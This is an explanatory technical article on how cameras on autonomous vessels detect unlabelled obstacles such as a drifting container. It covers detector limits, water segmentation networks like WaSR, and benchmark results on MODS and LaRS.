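# Detecting unknown obstacles and unfamiliar scenes with ship cameras

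## What is an unknown obstacle, and why can a trained detector miss it?

Autonomous and remotely operated vessels carry cameras to see what lies in the water ahead. Cameras are inexpensive for what they deliver, and Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* that the rich colour and semantic information cameras provide makes them the natural centre of a ship's sensor suite. The software that processes the images is often a vessel detector, a trained model that draws boxes around objects and assigns each one a class from a fixed list. People wrote that list and labelled the training images before the voyage. An unknown obstacle is anything in the water that is not on the list.

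In an invented example, an autonomous vessel is making 10 knots towards a 20-foot shipping container that floats half-submerged 300 metres ahead. The vessel will reach it in just under a minute. Its detector has three classes: ship, boat and buoy. The container would also look small to the camera. Iancu, Zelioli and colleagues (2021) recorded the images for *ABOShips* from a Finnish sightseeing boat, with a camera that covered 65 degrees in 1,920 pixels. In an image from such a camera, a container lying broadside at 300 metres would be only about 30 pixels wide and six or seven high.

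### What the detector does with the container

A detector locates and classifies objects. Iancu and colleagues distinguish two designs. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region. One-stage detectors treat positions across the image as potential objects and classify them in a single step. Both designs produce a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, such as 0.5, because otherwise the screen would fill with doubtful boxes.

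The class list is a physical part of the network. When Nanda, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *KOLOMVERSE*, adapted detectors trained on everyday photographs to Korean waters, they replaced a final layer with 80 classes by one with five. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, that final layer produces a raw score z for each class and one more for "background", and the softmax function turns these into confidences:

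p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The confidences add up to 1. Many one-stage detectors score each class separately, so their confidences need not add up to 1, but they also have no output for an unlisted class. There are therefore three possible outcomes for the container.

A detector may draw no box around an unknown obstacle. During training, everything without a label counts as background, and the model learns to ignore it. *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision* (2025) used footage of navigational aids filmed from rented boats on the US east coast, and left any buoy missing from the nautical chart unlabelled as a negative example. This suited the paper's aim of matching buoys to charts, but it trains a model to ignore real buoys. *Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unknown objects that appear unlabelled in the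 training images from those that never appear at all. If drifting containers had appeared unlabelled in the training footage, the detector would have learned to treat them as background. If none had appeared, training would not have determined how the detector responds to them, and the designers could only find out by testing it.

The container may instead get a confident wrong class. Suppose the raw scores are 0.5 for ship, 1.0 for boat, 4.0 for buoy and 1.5 for background. The softmax gives "buoy" a confidence of 86%. If all four scores were 3 lower, as if the object resembled everything on the list much less, the confidence would still be 86%, because only the differences between scores count. A high confidence therefore means only that "buoy" scored well above the other classes, and the object may still look little like a buoy. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set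 Conditions* (2017) describes this as the standing problem of models trained on a closed list of classes, which must pick a known label and often give it high confidence. *OSAD* (2024) reports similar errors for aircraft in radar images, where closed-set detectors tend either to overlook unknown objects or to assign them a known class.

The detector may instead respond weakly to the container. It draws a box labelled "boat" with a confidence of 0.3, and the threshold removes the box before any other system on board receives it. There is less evidence for this kind of miss, and the closest comes from sonar. *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) tested networks on objects absent from training, including a wrench and a large tyre in a water tank. The networks generally gave these high scores for being an object of some kind, though one network scored them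 lower than the objects it had trained on. The paper judged these results by eye and did not measure accuracy, but they suggest that a detector does respond to some of the objects it "misses", and that the threshold then removes their boxes.

Missing an obstacle is worse than mislabelling it, because a container labelled "buoy" still has a box around it that a collision-avoidance system can steer clear of. Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023) accordingly treat a wrong obstacle type as less critical than a missed obstacle in *LaRS*, their benchmark for small unmanned craft. Ammar and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, call both dangerous. At sea, a wrong label is harmful because it can lead a planner to make false assumptions, such as predicting that a container labelled "boat" will move or give way.

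### How much of the sea has a label

*A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar, 2024) compares 38 datasets for unmanned surface vehicles (USVs), which are mostly small craft. Several of the datasets with longer lists of object types have 10 to 14 types: 10 in the Singapore Maritime Dataset, 12 in SeaSAW, 13 each in MCShips, GLSD and MVDD13, and 14 in WSODD. These counts overstate the variety of objects covered, since many of the types are different kinds of ship.

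| Dataset | Images | What has a label |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Maritime Dataset | 17,450 | Ferry, buoy, vessel/ship, speed boat, boat, kayak, sail boat, swimming person, flying bird/plane, other |
| SeaShips | 31,455 | Ore carrier, bulk cargo carrier, general cargo ship, container ship, fishing boat, passenger ship |
| MCShips | 14,709 | Six warship types, seven civilian ship types |
| ABOships | 9,880 | Nine vessel types, seamarks, miscellaneous floaters |
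| KOLOMVERSE | 2,151,470 | Ship, buoy, fishnet buoy, lighthouse, wind farm |
| LaRS | 4,006 | Boat, row boat, paddle board, buoy, swimmer, animal, float, other; also water, sky and static obstacles |

Trinh and colleagues sort the labelled objects into 29 categories. Container ships, submarines and missile boats each have one. A loose container does not.

More images alone do not solve this problem. KOLOMVERSE is by far the largest set in the table, drawn from 5,845 hours of video from 17 ships, but 83% of its labelled objects are ships and only about 1.5% are buoys. Nanda and colleagues also removed monotonous frames that showed only sea and islands and none of the five classes. They would quite likely also have removed a frame of open water with one dark corner of steel in it.

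Some lists do have a catch-all "other" class, but it covers less than its name suggests because a model learns it from the particular objects that annotators put there. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* distinguishes "known unknowns", which are labelled as negatives in training, from "unknown unknowns", which training never contained and which no one can train a detector to reject. Even if the "other" class includes a floating log, we know little about how the model will respond to a container.

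A dataset's purpose also affects which classes it includes. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection in Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2023) describes drone datasets that have classes for life rafts, oil slicks, wood and surfboards because their makers intended them for surveillance or rescue. But those images were taken from above, while a camera on a ship's bridge captures the same raft edge-on against the waves.

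### Unfamiliar objects, conditions and situations

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model when it differs from the data on which that model was trained, so even a common scene can be OOD. Iancu and colleagues collected their images over 13 days in June and July, between 10:15 and 16:45. For a detector trained only on those images, an ordinary December night in the same archipelago is OOD. *Uncovering Anomalous Events for Marine Environmental Monitoring via Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) distinguishes anomaly detection, which looks for unusual appearance or motion, from OOD detection, which flags inputs outside the training distribution so that nobody relies on a confident wrong answer. In practice the two fields share many methods.

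The container is a novel object, meaning that it belongs to none of the classes the detector was trained on. Researchers call this semantic shift. Deciding what counts as unknown is hard, because "everything not on the list" includes piers, wave crests and the anchor on a ship's bow. Ammar and colleagues count an unlisted object as unknown only if it belongs to a broad family that the list already covers, such as an unlisted vehicle where other vehicles have labels. This rule makes scoring cleaner, but it would suit an unusual type of ferry much better than a container, because a steel box doesn't fit any family suggested by "ship, boat, buoy".

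A condition shift leaves the kinds of object alone and changes the weather, light, sea state or camera; the usual technical name is covariate shift. Haze shows the mechanism. Liu and colleagues give the standard model of a hazy image:

g(x) = f(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x))

Here f is the clear image, t the share of light that gets through, and A the brightness of the haze. If the container has a brightness of 0.2 and the water beside it 0.4, with A at 0.9 and only 30% of the light getting through, the two become 0.69 and 0.75. The contrast shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, in proportion to t, and a ship or a buoy at the same distance would fade just as much. Datasets tend to contain few images from these conditions for practical reasons. Nanda and colleagues collected no data when winds reached 14 metres per second or waves reached 4 metres, because the ships could not sail, and they left images unannotated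 where glare or weak light made the objects hard to identify.

In the remaining kind of case, every object may be familiar but the situation is unusual. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a vessel on fire and the flag that signals divers in the water. A detector can correctly label a burning boat "boat", but it is dangerous for a planner to steer past it at the usual distance. The flag warns of people below the surface, whom the camera cannot see. Christensen and colleagues describe these as cases where the right action depends on what the scene means, which geometry alone does not show. *Survey on video anomaly detection in dynamic scenes with moving cameras* (Jiao, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of an anomaly, because what is normal in one setting is abnormal in another. For example, a container is normal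 on a ship's deck but is an obstacle when it is floating in the water.

### Water as a background

Much of the research on unfamiliar objects comes from road driving, where the background is simpler than it is on water. Asphalt is still and looks much the same from one second to the next. The whole surface of the water moves, reflects the shore and sky, glitters in the sun, and has no fixed texture against which an unfamiliar object would stand out.

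*Challenges in video based object detection in maritime scenario using computer vision* (Prasad, Prasath and colleagues, 2016) explains why methods that learn the background and subtract it fail at sea. These methods cope with limited motion, such as rustling trees, but waves never stop and cover the whole scene. Waves also move in a correlated way, which the software takes as a sign of a real object, so it registers wakes, foam and specks of light as objects. The camera moves too. In 11 videos shot from a moving vessel, the horizon strayed up to 468 pixels from its average position, compared with at most 14 pixels in 28 videos shot from the shore. Prasad and colleagues ran the 34 entries from a 2014 competition on their Singapore footage. The three methods whose results they show either marked patches of water as objects or lost real objects while suppressing the water.

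Žust and colleagues judge modern learned detectors far more resistant to glitter and mirroring than those older methods, but so weak on rare object types that finding buoys, people and animals is close to anomaly detection. Reflections still caused some errors. To find hard images for LaRS, they ran a leading segmentation network and kept frames in which it had mistaken reflections for obstacles. Waves break over the container, so a detector can mistake it for foam or mistake foam for a container. One response is to label the water instead of naming objects, and to count whatever interrupts the water as an obstacle.

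### Where a check can sit

A runtime monitor checks, while the vessel operates, whether the perception model's input or output can be trusted. According to Christensen and colleagues, a monitor is needed because the conditions in which a trained model works are implicit in its training data, so no one can simply write them down and keep the ship within them. Most monitors compute an anomaly score, which rises as the input looks less like the training data, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

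The check can run on the input image, before the detector processes it. One method trains a second network to reproduce normal images. This network reproduces abnormal images badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. The check can also run inside the detector, on its features, the lists of numbers into which it condenses an image. If the features of the present scene are far from those of the training scenes, something has changed. Christensen and colleagues use a fast monitor of this type to decide when to call a slower vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in words. A check at the output uses the detector's boxes and confidences, for instance by measuring how uncertain the predictions are.

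A monitor's position determines which failures it can catch. Ammar and colleagues note that one group of OOD methods for detectors only reclassifies objects the detector has already found. Such a monitor might usefully change the false "buoy" to "unknown", but it cannot flag the container if the detector never drew a box around it. A check on the features of the entire image does not need boxes and may respond to fog or an unfamiliar harbour. However, a patch of 30 by 7 pixels could easily leave the overall score unchanged, and even a correct alarm would not show where the container is.

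If such a monitor checks one image per second and raises a false alarm on one in a hundred, it produces 36 false alarms an hour, which no operator will tolerate for long. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor may then detect the container too late or never. The response also has to be ready before the alarm comes, because the container is less than a minute ahead. Christensen and colleagues point out that a vessel cannot always stop and that stopping can add to the danger, so stopping may not be the right response.

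## How can a camera find obstacles without naming them?

A camera system can find the floating container without identifying it as a container, as long as the system recognises the surrounding water. In water segmentation, which relies on this idea, a model labels every pixel of an image as water, sky or obstacle, so a container, a log and a pier all get the same label. Žust and Kristan (2022) justify this scheme in *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* on the grounds that everything except water can be an obstacle.

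The software uses simple geometry to turn the labelled image into a list of obstacles. It groups water pixels that touch each other and treats the largest group as the navigable area. This removes stray patches mislabelled as water, such as part of a blue hull on the quay. The software then traces the upper edge of the navigable area, where the sea meets a shore, a pier or the horizon. Finally, it looks for patches of non-water pixels within this area that are surrounded by water, and reports each one as an obstacle.

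An object can be missing from this list even when its pixels are labelled correctly. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues, 2015) shows two images of a scuba diver surfacing close to the water edge. The model labelled the diver as non-water in both. In one image, the edge ran above the diver, and the software reported an obstacle. In the other, the edge ran below the diver, who merged with whatever lay beyond the water, and the software reported nothing. A collision-avoidance system therefore needs the water edge as well as the list.

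### The 2015 model: three layers and an outlier class

Kristan and colleagues built their model for a 2.2-metre electric catamaran that worked in the port of Koper, Slovenia. They assumed that a sea image consists of three roughly stacked regions, with water at the bottom, sky at the top, and land, moored boats, haze or a mixture of these in between. The regions can tilt and change size, and the water edge does not have to be straight. Some earlier methods looked for a straight horizon and searched for obstacles below it, which fails near a shore or in a marina.

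The model describes each pixel i by five numbers, y_i: its two coordinates and its three colour values. The probability of those numbers is

p(y_i) = Σ_k π_ik · φ(y_i | μ_k, C_k) + π_i4 · U, with k = 1, 2, 3

Each φ is a Gaussian, or bell curve, for one of the three regions, with average μ_k and spread C_k. The weight π_ik is the prior probability that pixel i belongs to region k. U is a constant that accounts for unknown objects. The software shrinks the image to 50 × 50 pixels and sets U to 1/2,500 everywhere. A pixel whose colour and position fit none of the three bell curves gets more of its probability from this constant, and the model classes it as an outlier. This requires no examples of obstacles beforehand. A pixel counts as water only if water is the most probable of the four options.

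To fit the curves, the software repeatedly calculates how likely each pixel is to belong to each region, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the averages and spreads. This takes about three rounds, or 10 milliseconds per frame. The fit for each frame starts partly from the previous frame's result. Refitting the curves to every frame lets the model relearn the water's colour as the light changes. It needs manual labels on only 20 images, to estimate roughly where the regions usually lie.

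Colour alone would produce many false detections, because a speck of glitter differs in colour from the water around it. To reduce these, Kristan and colleagues used a Markov random field, which makes each pixel's probabilities depend on those of its neighbours. A bright pixel surrounded by water pixels becomes more likely to be labelled as water, while unusual pixels in a larger group reinforce one another and can still be detected. In ten videos under normal conditions, this reduced false detections from 0.109 to 0.039 per frame. In two videos filmed straight into the sun, it reduced them from 0.932 to 0.134. The share of real obstacles found under normal conditions also rose, from 71% to 77%. But the method suppresses isolated pixels, so it may miss a distant container that is only a pixel or so in the image.

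### WaSR: learning what water looks like

Bell curves over colour and position describe the sea only crudely, because foam, wakes and reflected hills all count as water but differ widely in colour. Bovcon and Kristan (2020), in *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles*, replaced the curves with a neural network, WaSR, and kept the geometric steps that follow.

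WaSR consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a 101-layer network that starts with weights learned from everyday photographs and condenses the image into features on progressively coarser grids. Some of its filters sample points with gaps between them, so each feature covers a wider area. This helps because glitter and a small buoy can look alike up close and differ mainly in their surroundings. The decoder combines coarse features from the last stage, which are better at telling water from objects, with finer features from earlier stages, which preserve detail. It outputs labels on a grid a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as WaSR's input, and the software enlarges the result.

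The decoder also receives information from outside the image. In haze, the sea fades into the sky and the camera cannot show where one ends. The software can still calculate where the horizon should be, using the boat's inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures tilt. It then draws a mask with ones below the horizon and zeros above, and feeds this to the decoder at several stages. Bovcon and Kristan tested three ways to draw the horizon in *WaSR*, a longer paper on the same network. The mask raised recall, the share of real obstacles found, from 90.6% without inertial data to 96.5%. A line along the horizon and a map of distances from it both gave lower recall than the camera alone. The mask helps most when the boat faces open water.

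The most distinctive part of WaSR is an extra term in its loss, the number that training tries to make small. An ordinary loss only checks whether the final label is right. The extra term acts earlier, on the encoder's features, and pushes those of water and obstacles apart:

L_ws = N_O / (N_C · N_W) · Σ_c [ Σ_{i∈W} (x_i^c − μ^c)² / Σ_{j∈O} (x_j^c − μ^c)² ]

W and O are the sets of water and obstacle pixels in a training image, and they contain N_W and N_O pixels. Each pixel has N_C feature values, one per channel. x_i^c is the value of channel c at pixel i, and μ^c is the average of that channel over the water pixels. For one channel, the loss is the mean squared distance of the water features from μ^c divided by the mean squared distance of the obstacle features from μ^c.

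For example, if the scatter is 0.04 and the distance 0.08, the channel contributes 0.5. If training reduces the scatter to 0.02 and raises the distance to 2, it contributes 0.01. Training therefore moves glitter, ripples and reflections close together in feature space and obstacles away from them. The formula does not require obstacles to be close to one another, which is useful because a swimmer and a pier have little in common except that neither is water.

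Bovcon and Kristan add this separation term to a focal loss and a small penalty on large network weights. The focal loss gives difficult pixels more weight than the easy water and sky pixels that fill most images. In their tests, the separation term raised recall from 92.1% to 96.5% and cut false detections from 4.5 to 3.0 per hundred images.

### The training images

Training a network of this kind requires images with a label on every pixel. For *The MaSTr1325 dataset for training deep USV obstacle detection models*, Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues picked 1,325 images by hand from about 50 hours of footage, choosing them to cover fog, cloud, sunrise and bright sun. A two-metre craft had recorded the footage near Koper over 24 months. Annotators labelled the regions of each image as sea, sky or "environment" (obstacles and land), and marked the borders between regions as unknown so that training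 would ignore them. Labelling took about 20 minutes per image, or roughly 440 hours in total.

Bovcon and colleagues then made more images by rotating the originals and changing their colours. They took the new colours from seven images in MODD2, the videos they also used to test the networks. The test videos came from a similar craft in the same coastal waters as the original images. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a known harbour, but it makes the results weak evidence of how well the networks would work in unfamiliar light or on an unfamiliar sea.

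Labelling costs limit how many waters a dataset can cover, and Žust and Kristan (2022), in *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, found a cheaper method. An annotator draws only the water edge and a box around each floating obstacle, which takes about a minute. The horizon comes from the IMU. Simple rules then fill in many of the pixels:

- Water cannot be above the water edge or the horizon.
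- Sky cannot be below either of them.
- Below the water edge, an obstacle can only be inside a box.

If these rules leave only one possible label for a pixel, the pixel gets that label. Pixels just above the water edge are labeled as obstacles, with less weight the higher they are. The network first trains on these partial labels and ignores the other pixels, with an extra loss that makes each predicted obstacle reach the sides of its box. Next, the software computes an average feature vector for water, sky, static obstacles and each boxed object. It gives each remaining pixel the label of the average its features most resemble. The network then trains again on the completed labels.

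Networks trained on these weak labels did slightly better than the same networks trained on full labels, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Žust and Kristan suspect that the training objectives fit the task better, since the exact outline of a treetop against the sky matters little for steering a boat. However, the third rule causes a problem for unknown obstacles. If an annotator overlooks a dark object in the waves, it has no box, so the rules label it as water with full confidence. The network then learns to ignore such objects, just as a vessel detector learns to ignore anything without a label.

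### Several frames and smaller computers

Even a person can find it hard to tell a boat from its reflection in a single image. It becomes easier over several frames, because the moving water bends and breaks up the reflection while the boat keeps its shape. WaSR-T, the network in *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, uses this difference. It stores the features of the five previous frames and filters them in space and time, within a small neighbourhood around each point.

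Žust and Kristan trained WaSR-T on MaSTr1478, which they made by adding the preceding frames to every MaSTr1325 image and including 153 new images of reflections, glitter and low light. On a benchmark of about 100 video sequences, WaSR-T produced 1,540 false detections, compared with 2,492 for the single-frame network, and found almost the same number of obstacles. The IMU no longer improved the results, so they left it out. The method depends on moving water, because reflections on a completely still surface keep their shape as objects do, and WaSR-T can still mistake them for objects. It also misses thin objects and small ones inside a reflection.

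WaSR needs a powerful graphics processor, which small craft often cannot carry. *eWaSR* (Teršek, Žust and Kristan, 2023) replaces its 101-layer encoder with one of 18 layers and simplifies the decoder. eWaSR runs at 5.5 frames per second on the OAK-D, a stereo camera with a built-in processor that draws about 7.5 watts. WaSR does not fit in that camera's memory. At 10 knots, a vessel covers just under a metre between frames, so the frame rate is not the main limitation. Overall accuracy on the benchmark hardly fell, but eWaSR performs poorly on large uniform surfaces such as the flat sides of boats, where WaSR does better. The side of a steel container may cause the same problem at close range, because it is also large and uniform.

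Networks designed specifically for maritime scenes may matter less than they used to. *MULTIAQUA* (2025) cites results in which general-purpose segmentation networks significantly outperform maritime ones. The three labels and the geometry do not depend on which network classifies the pixels.

### Does "not water" include objects that nobody labelled?

The argument for water segmentation is that a model trained to recognize water should reject anything else, even a kind of object absent from its training images. Teršek and colleagues write that the leading methods excel at detecting obstacles "including those not seen during training". Their own experiments cannot confirm this because they score all obstacles together, without separate results for the unseen kinds.

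The most useful evidence comes from the longer WaSR paper, in which Bovcon and Kristan trained one version of the network with the loss above, which gathers the water features into a tight cluster, and another that clustered the obstacle features instead. On videos from Koper, the water-clustering version found 96.5% of obstacles and the obstacle-clustering version found 94.5%. On 13 sequences from Singapore, with a different camera, different water and different boats, they found 94.1% and 87.2%, so the gap grew from 2 points to about 7. Bovcon and Kristan explain that the training set contains a limited number of obstacles, so a network that concentrates on their appearance misses water-like obstacles that differ greatly from those in the training set.

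This result partly supports the argument. It shows that learning to recognise water transfers better than learning to recognise obstacles, but the Singapore footage differed from the training footage in many ways at once. Most of the labelled objects in that dataset are also vessels, so the result does not show how often either version would find a container.

WaSR can also miss obstacles unlike those in its training images. The 2015 model has an outlier class for anything that fits no other class, but WaSR chooses only between water, sky and obstacle, all learned from examples. Its separation term pushes the features of obstacles in the training images away from those of water, but it does not constrain the features of other objects. If a container's features fall nearer to those of water than to those of the training obstacles, WaSR labels the container as water. In this sense "obstacle"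 is a learned class with a very broad definition, and it shares some of the weakness of the "other" class in a vessel detector.

Bovcon and colleagues give some indication of how much the network learns about obstacles. When they increased the training set from 200 images to 1,325, a network of an earlier design found 409 of 679 obstacles instead of 362, but its false detections rose from 45 to 145. Many of the new errors were reflections of boats, which the network detected because it had learned what boats look like. With 500 images, it had already found 410 obstacles, with 70 false detections. Adding more images from the same harbour after that increased false detections without helping the network find more obstacles, at least until colour changes and rotations were added to the training.

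Dark and wet objects are also a problem, because they can look like water. Kristan and colleagues show an image in which part of a boat looked so much like water that the model labelled it as water, although it corrected this in later frames. A simplified, invented version of their model shows the effect of sea state. Suppose that the container has a brightness of 0.2 and the water an average of 0.4. On a calm day, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the container is 2.5 standard deviations from the average, and the bell curve for water has dropped to 4% of its peak. In choppy water with dark troughs and white foam, the standard deviation might be 0.16. The curve is then still at 46% of its peak, and the container could easily be mistaken for a trough. WaSR uses much richer features, but it has the same problem, because the more kinds of water it learns to accept, the more objects may resemble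 one of them.

Unfamiliar water causes the opposite error. If the training data lacked a certain pattern of ripples, the model treats it as "not water" and the software reports an obstacle. The water-clustering version of WaSR produced 3.0 false detections per hundred images on the Koper videos and 27.2 in Singapore, mostly on foam, wakes and new water textures. A network can therefore detect a high share of obstacles in a new port and still raise too many false alarms to steer by. The three labels don't separate false alarms from real objects, because the network labels both unfamiliar water and unfamiliar steel as "obstacle". Žust and Kristan describe the scheme as anomaly segmentation, but it doesn't score how unfamiliar something looks.

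### The container in pixels

The method can miss the container if it appears too small in the image, even when it looks nothing like water. The camera on the 2015 catamaran was 0.7 metres above the water and recorded 640 × 480 pixels with a field of view of about 55 degrees. If that field of view is horizontal, an object's size in pixels is 615 times its size in metres, divided by its distance in metres. The container is 6.1 metres long, lies broadside to the camera and rises 1.3 metres above the surface.

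The table gives its size at 300 metres and at 50 metres. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers 50 metres in about ten seconds. Bovcon and colleagues also define the danger zone for their own craft as the distance it covers in ten seconds, but that is only 15 metres at its average speed of 1.5 metres per second. WaSR shrinks its input to 512 × 384 pixels.

| Stage | Container at 300 m (width × height) | Container at 50 m (width × height) |
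|---|---|---|
| Camera image, 640 × 480 | 12 × 3 pixels | 75 × 16 pixels |
| Input to WaSR, 512 × 384 | 10 × 2 pixels | 60 × 13 pixels |
| Output grid of WaSR, 128 × 96 | 2.5 × 0.5 cells | 15 × 3 cells |
| Grid of the 2015 model, 50 × 50 | 1 × 0.3 cells | 6 × 1.7 cells |

At 300 metres, the container fills about a third of one cell in the 2015 model. Its colour blends with the water in that cell, and the neighbouring cells then pull the result further towards water. WaSR does better because its encoder processes the image before the grid becomes coarse, but the container is still only half a cell high in the output. The container becomes a full cell high at about 160 metres in WaSR, half a minute before impact, and at about 83 metres in the 2015 model, 16 seconds before impact.

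These choices suited the craft they were made for. Kristan and colleagues matched their grid to the smallest objects they considered dangerous, and Bovcon and Kristan ignored anything smaller than 5 × 5 pixels because it posed no threat at that resolution. A catamaran with a top speed of 2.5 metres per second takes at least two minutes to cover 300 metres and can turn almost on the spot. A ship at 10 knots covers that distance in about one minute and needs much more room to turn.

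The low camera creates another problem, because on open water anything that stands higher than the camera rises above the horizon in the image, whatever its distance. From 0.7 metres, the top of the container therefore appears against the sky. Since the container never has water on all sides, it is not listed as an obstacle, however close it comes. It appears only as a notch in the water edge, 1.4 pixels deep at 300 metres and about 9 at 50 metres. The 2015 model traced this edge with an average error of 9 pixels, so a planner that relied on it could miss the notch until very late.

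From a ship's bridge 20 metres up, the same lens would show the container at 300 metres about 40 pixels below the horizon, surrounded by water. The final step could then report it if the model labelled its few pixels correctly. A sharper camera helps only if the network uses the extra pixels. The Finnish sightseeing boat's camera would record the container about 30 pixels wide, but shrinking the image from 1,920 pixels across to 512 would leave the container only 8 pixels wide.

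Newer systems have the same weakness. In the *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025), a competition for maritime vision systems, embedded networks with a fixed input size did worse when there were many small obstacles. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still list small objects and false detections near the horizon among the open problems. A distant container seen from a low camera appears as a small object on the horizon.

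## How well does water segmentation work on difficult scenes and unfamiliar objects?

Most of the evidence comes from two public benchmarks, MODS and LaRS. MODS consists of video from one small craft off the Slovenian coast, and its scoring emphasizes obstacles close to the boat. LaRS consists of images from lakes, rivers and seas around the world, and networks score much lower on it than on MODS. Both are fairly informative about reflections, darkness and small objects, but less so about unfamiliar objects, because neither deliberately keeps any kind of object out of the training images.

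### MODS and the zone close to the boat

*MODS* (Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues, 2021) contains 94 sequences with 80,828 stereo images, chosen from about 48 hours of footage. The footage came from eight voyages over seven months, on which a pilot steered the craft straight towards obstacles or close past them. Only every tenth image has labels, so the scores are based on about 8,000 images. Annotators drew a box around each vessel, person or "other" object in the water, and traced the line where piers and shores meet the water.

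A predicted water edge counts as correct where it lies within 20 pixels of the true one. An obstacle counts as found if the network labels about half of its pixels as obstacle. A patch of "obstacle" on open water is a false detection. If TP is the number of obstacles found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of obstacles missed, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

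F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if the network finds most obstacles and makes few false detections. Bovcon and colleagues calculate it for the whole image and again for the danger zone, the area within 15 metres of the craft.

WaSR, the maritime network described above, had the highest F1 of the 16 methods compared, at 91.4%. It found 87.5% of the obstacles, with a precision of 95.6%. RefineNet, a general-purpose network, found more obstacles (93.0%) but was less precise (89.1%). Inside the danger zone, WaSR found 92.1% of the obstacles, but about one in six of its detections there was false.

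Bovcon and colleagues report 2.6 false detections per hundred images for WaSR, which looks too low. They labelled 63,579 objects in about 8,000 images, so the precision and recall above imply about 32 false detections per hundred labelled images. The published figure would roughly fit if they had divided by all 80,828 images.

MODS also allows a comparison with networks that look for individual objects. Mask R-CNN, which draws a box and an outline around each object, found only 41.7% of the obstacles, far fewer than water segmentation did, mostly because it missed distant ones. In a separate test that compared boxes, all four object detectors had an F1 above 93% inside the danger zone but below 18% across the whole image, because they missed so many small, distant objects. The comparison therefore favours water segmentation for small objects but provides little evidence about unknown ones.

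Small objects were hard for WaSR too. It found 73% of objects smaller than 255 pixels in area, 96% of those between 255 and 900 pixels, and at least 98% of larger ones. The floating container at 300 metres would cover about 200 pixels in the images from the Finnish sightseeing boat, which puts it in the smallest group. WaSR found 97% of vessels but only 78% of "other" objects. Inside the danger zone, it found 88% of both people and "other" objects. People make up only 0.7% of all labels, so the figure for people is based on few examples.

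When the segmentation networks misplaced the water's edge, they put it too far away 90.5% of the time, which is dangerous because part of a pier or shore then counted as navigable water. In three foggy sequences, every method failed to label much of the distant land as an obstacle.

### Why a high overlap score can hide missed obstacles

Žust and colleagues assembled the 4,006 labelled key frames of LaRS from several sources. About a third are their own recordings, and another third come from MaSTr1325, the training set from Koper. A further 22% come from public videos found with searches such as "polar kayaking" and "boat ride in the rain". Each frame has tags from a list of 19 scene attributes, such as night, heavy reflections or a dirty lens. The test set has 1,203 images.

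The LaRS measures resemble those of MODS but are not identical. Water-edge accuracy is the share of correctly labelled pixels in a narrow band around the true edge. An obstacle counts as found only if the network labels more than 70% of its pixels as obstacle. Žust and colleagues also report mean overlap, the standard measure in general image segmentation, which its users call mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each of the three labels,

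overlap = pixels with the label in both prediction and truth / pixels with the label in either

and the mean overlap is the average for water, sky and obstacle.

This measure can be close to 100% even when a network misses a floating obstacle. Suppose that an image of one million pixels has 500,000 pixels of water, 300,000 of sky and 200,000 of obstacle. The container takes up 200 of the obstacle pixels, and the rest are shore. If a network labels the container as water and gets everything else right, the overlap is 100% for sky, 99.96% for water and 99.90% for obstacle. The mean is 99.95%, although the recall for floating obstacles is zero.

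A network with a higher mean overlap can still miss more obstacles. On LaRS, WaSR has a mean overlap of 96.6%, compared with 95.4% for DeepLabv3+, a general-purpose network. But DeepLabv3+ found 71.7% of the obstacles, while WaSR found 63.4%. DeepLabv3+ also has the higher obstacle F1, at 64.0% compared with 61.6%.

F1 can also reward a bad network. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* points out that a network that labels the entire image as obstacle is credited with finding every obstacle and gets only one false detection, despite its enormous size. With ten obstacles in the image, its F1 would be 95%. The MaCVi competitions therefore rank entries for three-label segmentation by F1 multiplied by mean overlap, which would give such a network a much lower score.

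### Progress since 2023, and how far it carries over to new waters

The best network in the original LaRS paper, K-Net, had an obstacle F1 of 73.4%. The winner of the 2024 MaCVi competition reached 79.9%. The 2025 winner, WaterFormer, reached 84.7%, with a recall of 88.0%, but it processes only 1.7 images per second on a powerful desktop graphics card. The 2026 competition had no track for three-label segmentation without a speed requirement, so its results can't be compared directly with WaterFormer's.

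The 2026 MaCVi workshop had a track for networks that must run at 30 frames per second or more on a small embedded device. The winner had an F1 of 66.0%, slightly below the previous year's winning 67.1% (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026, *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*). A small craft that has to process images on board therefore gets much worse detection than the headline results suggest. Mean overlap was also misleading in this track, since the second-placed network had the highest of the year's ranked entries, 94.4%, but an F1 of only 55.2%.

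All these networks were trained on LaRS images. Žust and colleagues also trained K-Net on older datasets and tested each version on LaRS, which gives a better idea of how well it works in unfamiliar waters. ROSEBUD, in the table below, is a set of 549 river images.

| Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaSTr1325 | 28.2% | 69.9% | 40.2% | 87.5% |
| MaSTr1478 | 52.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% | 93.6% |
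| ROSEBUD | 30.1% | 57.2% | 39.5% | 81.6% |
| MaSTr1478 and ROSEBUD | 55.0% | 67.5% | 60.6% | 92.9% |
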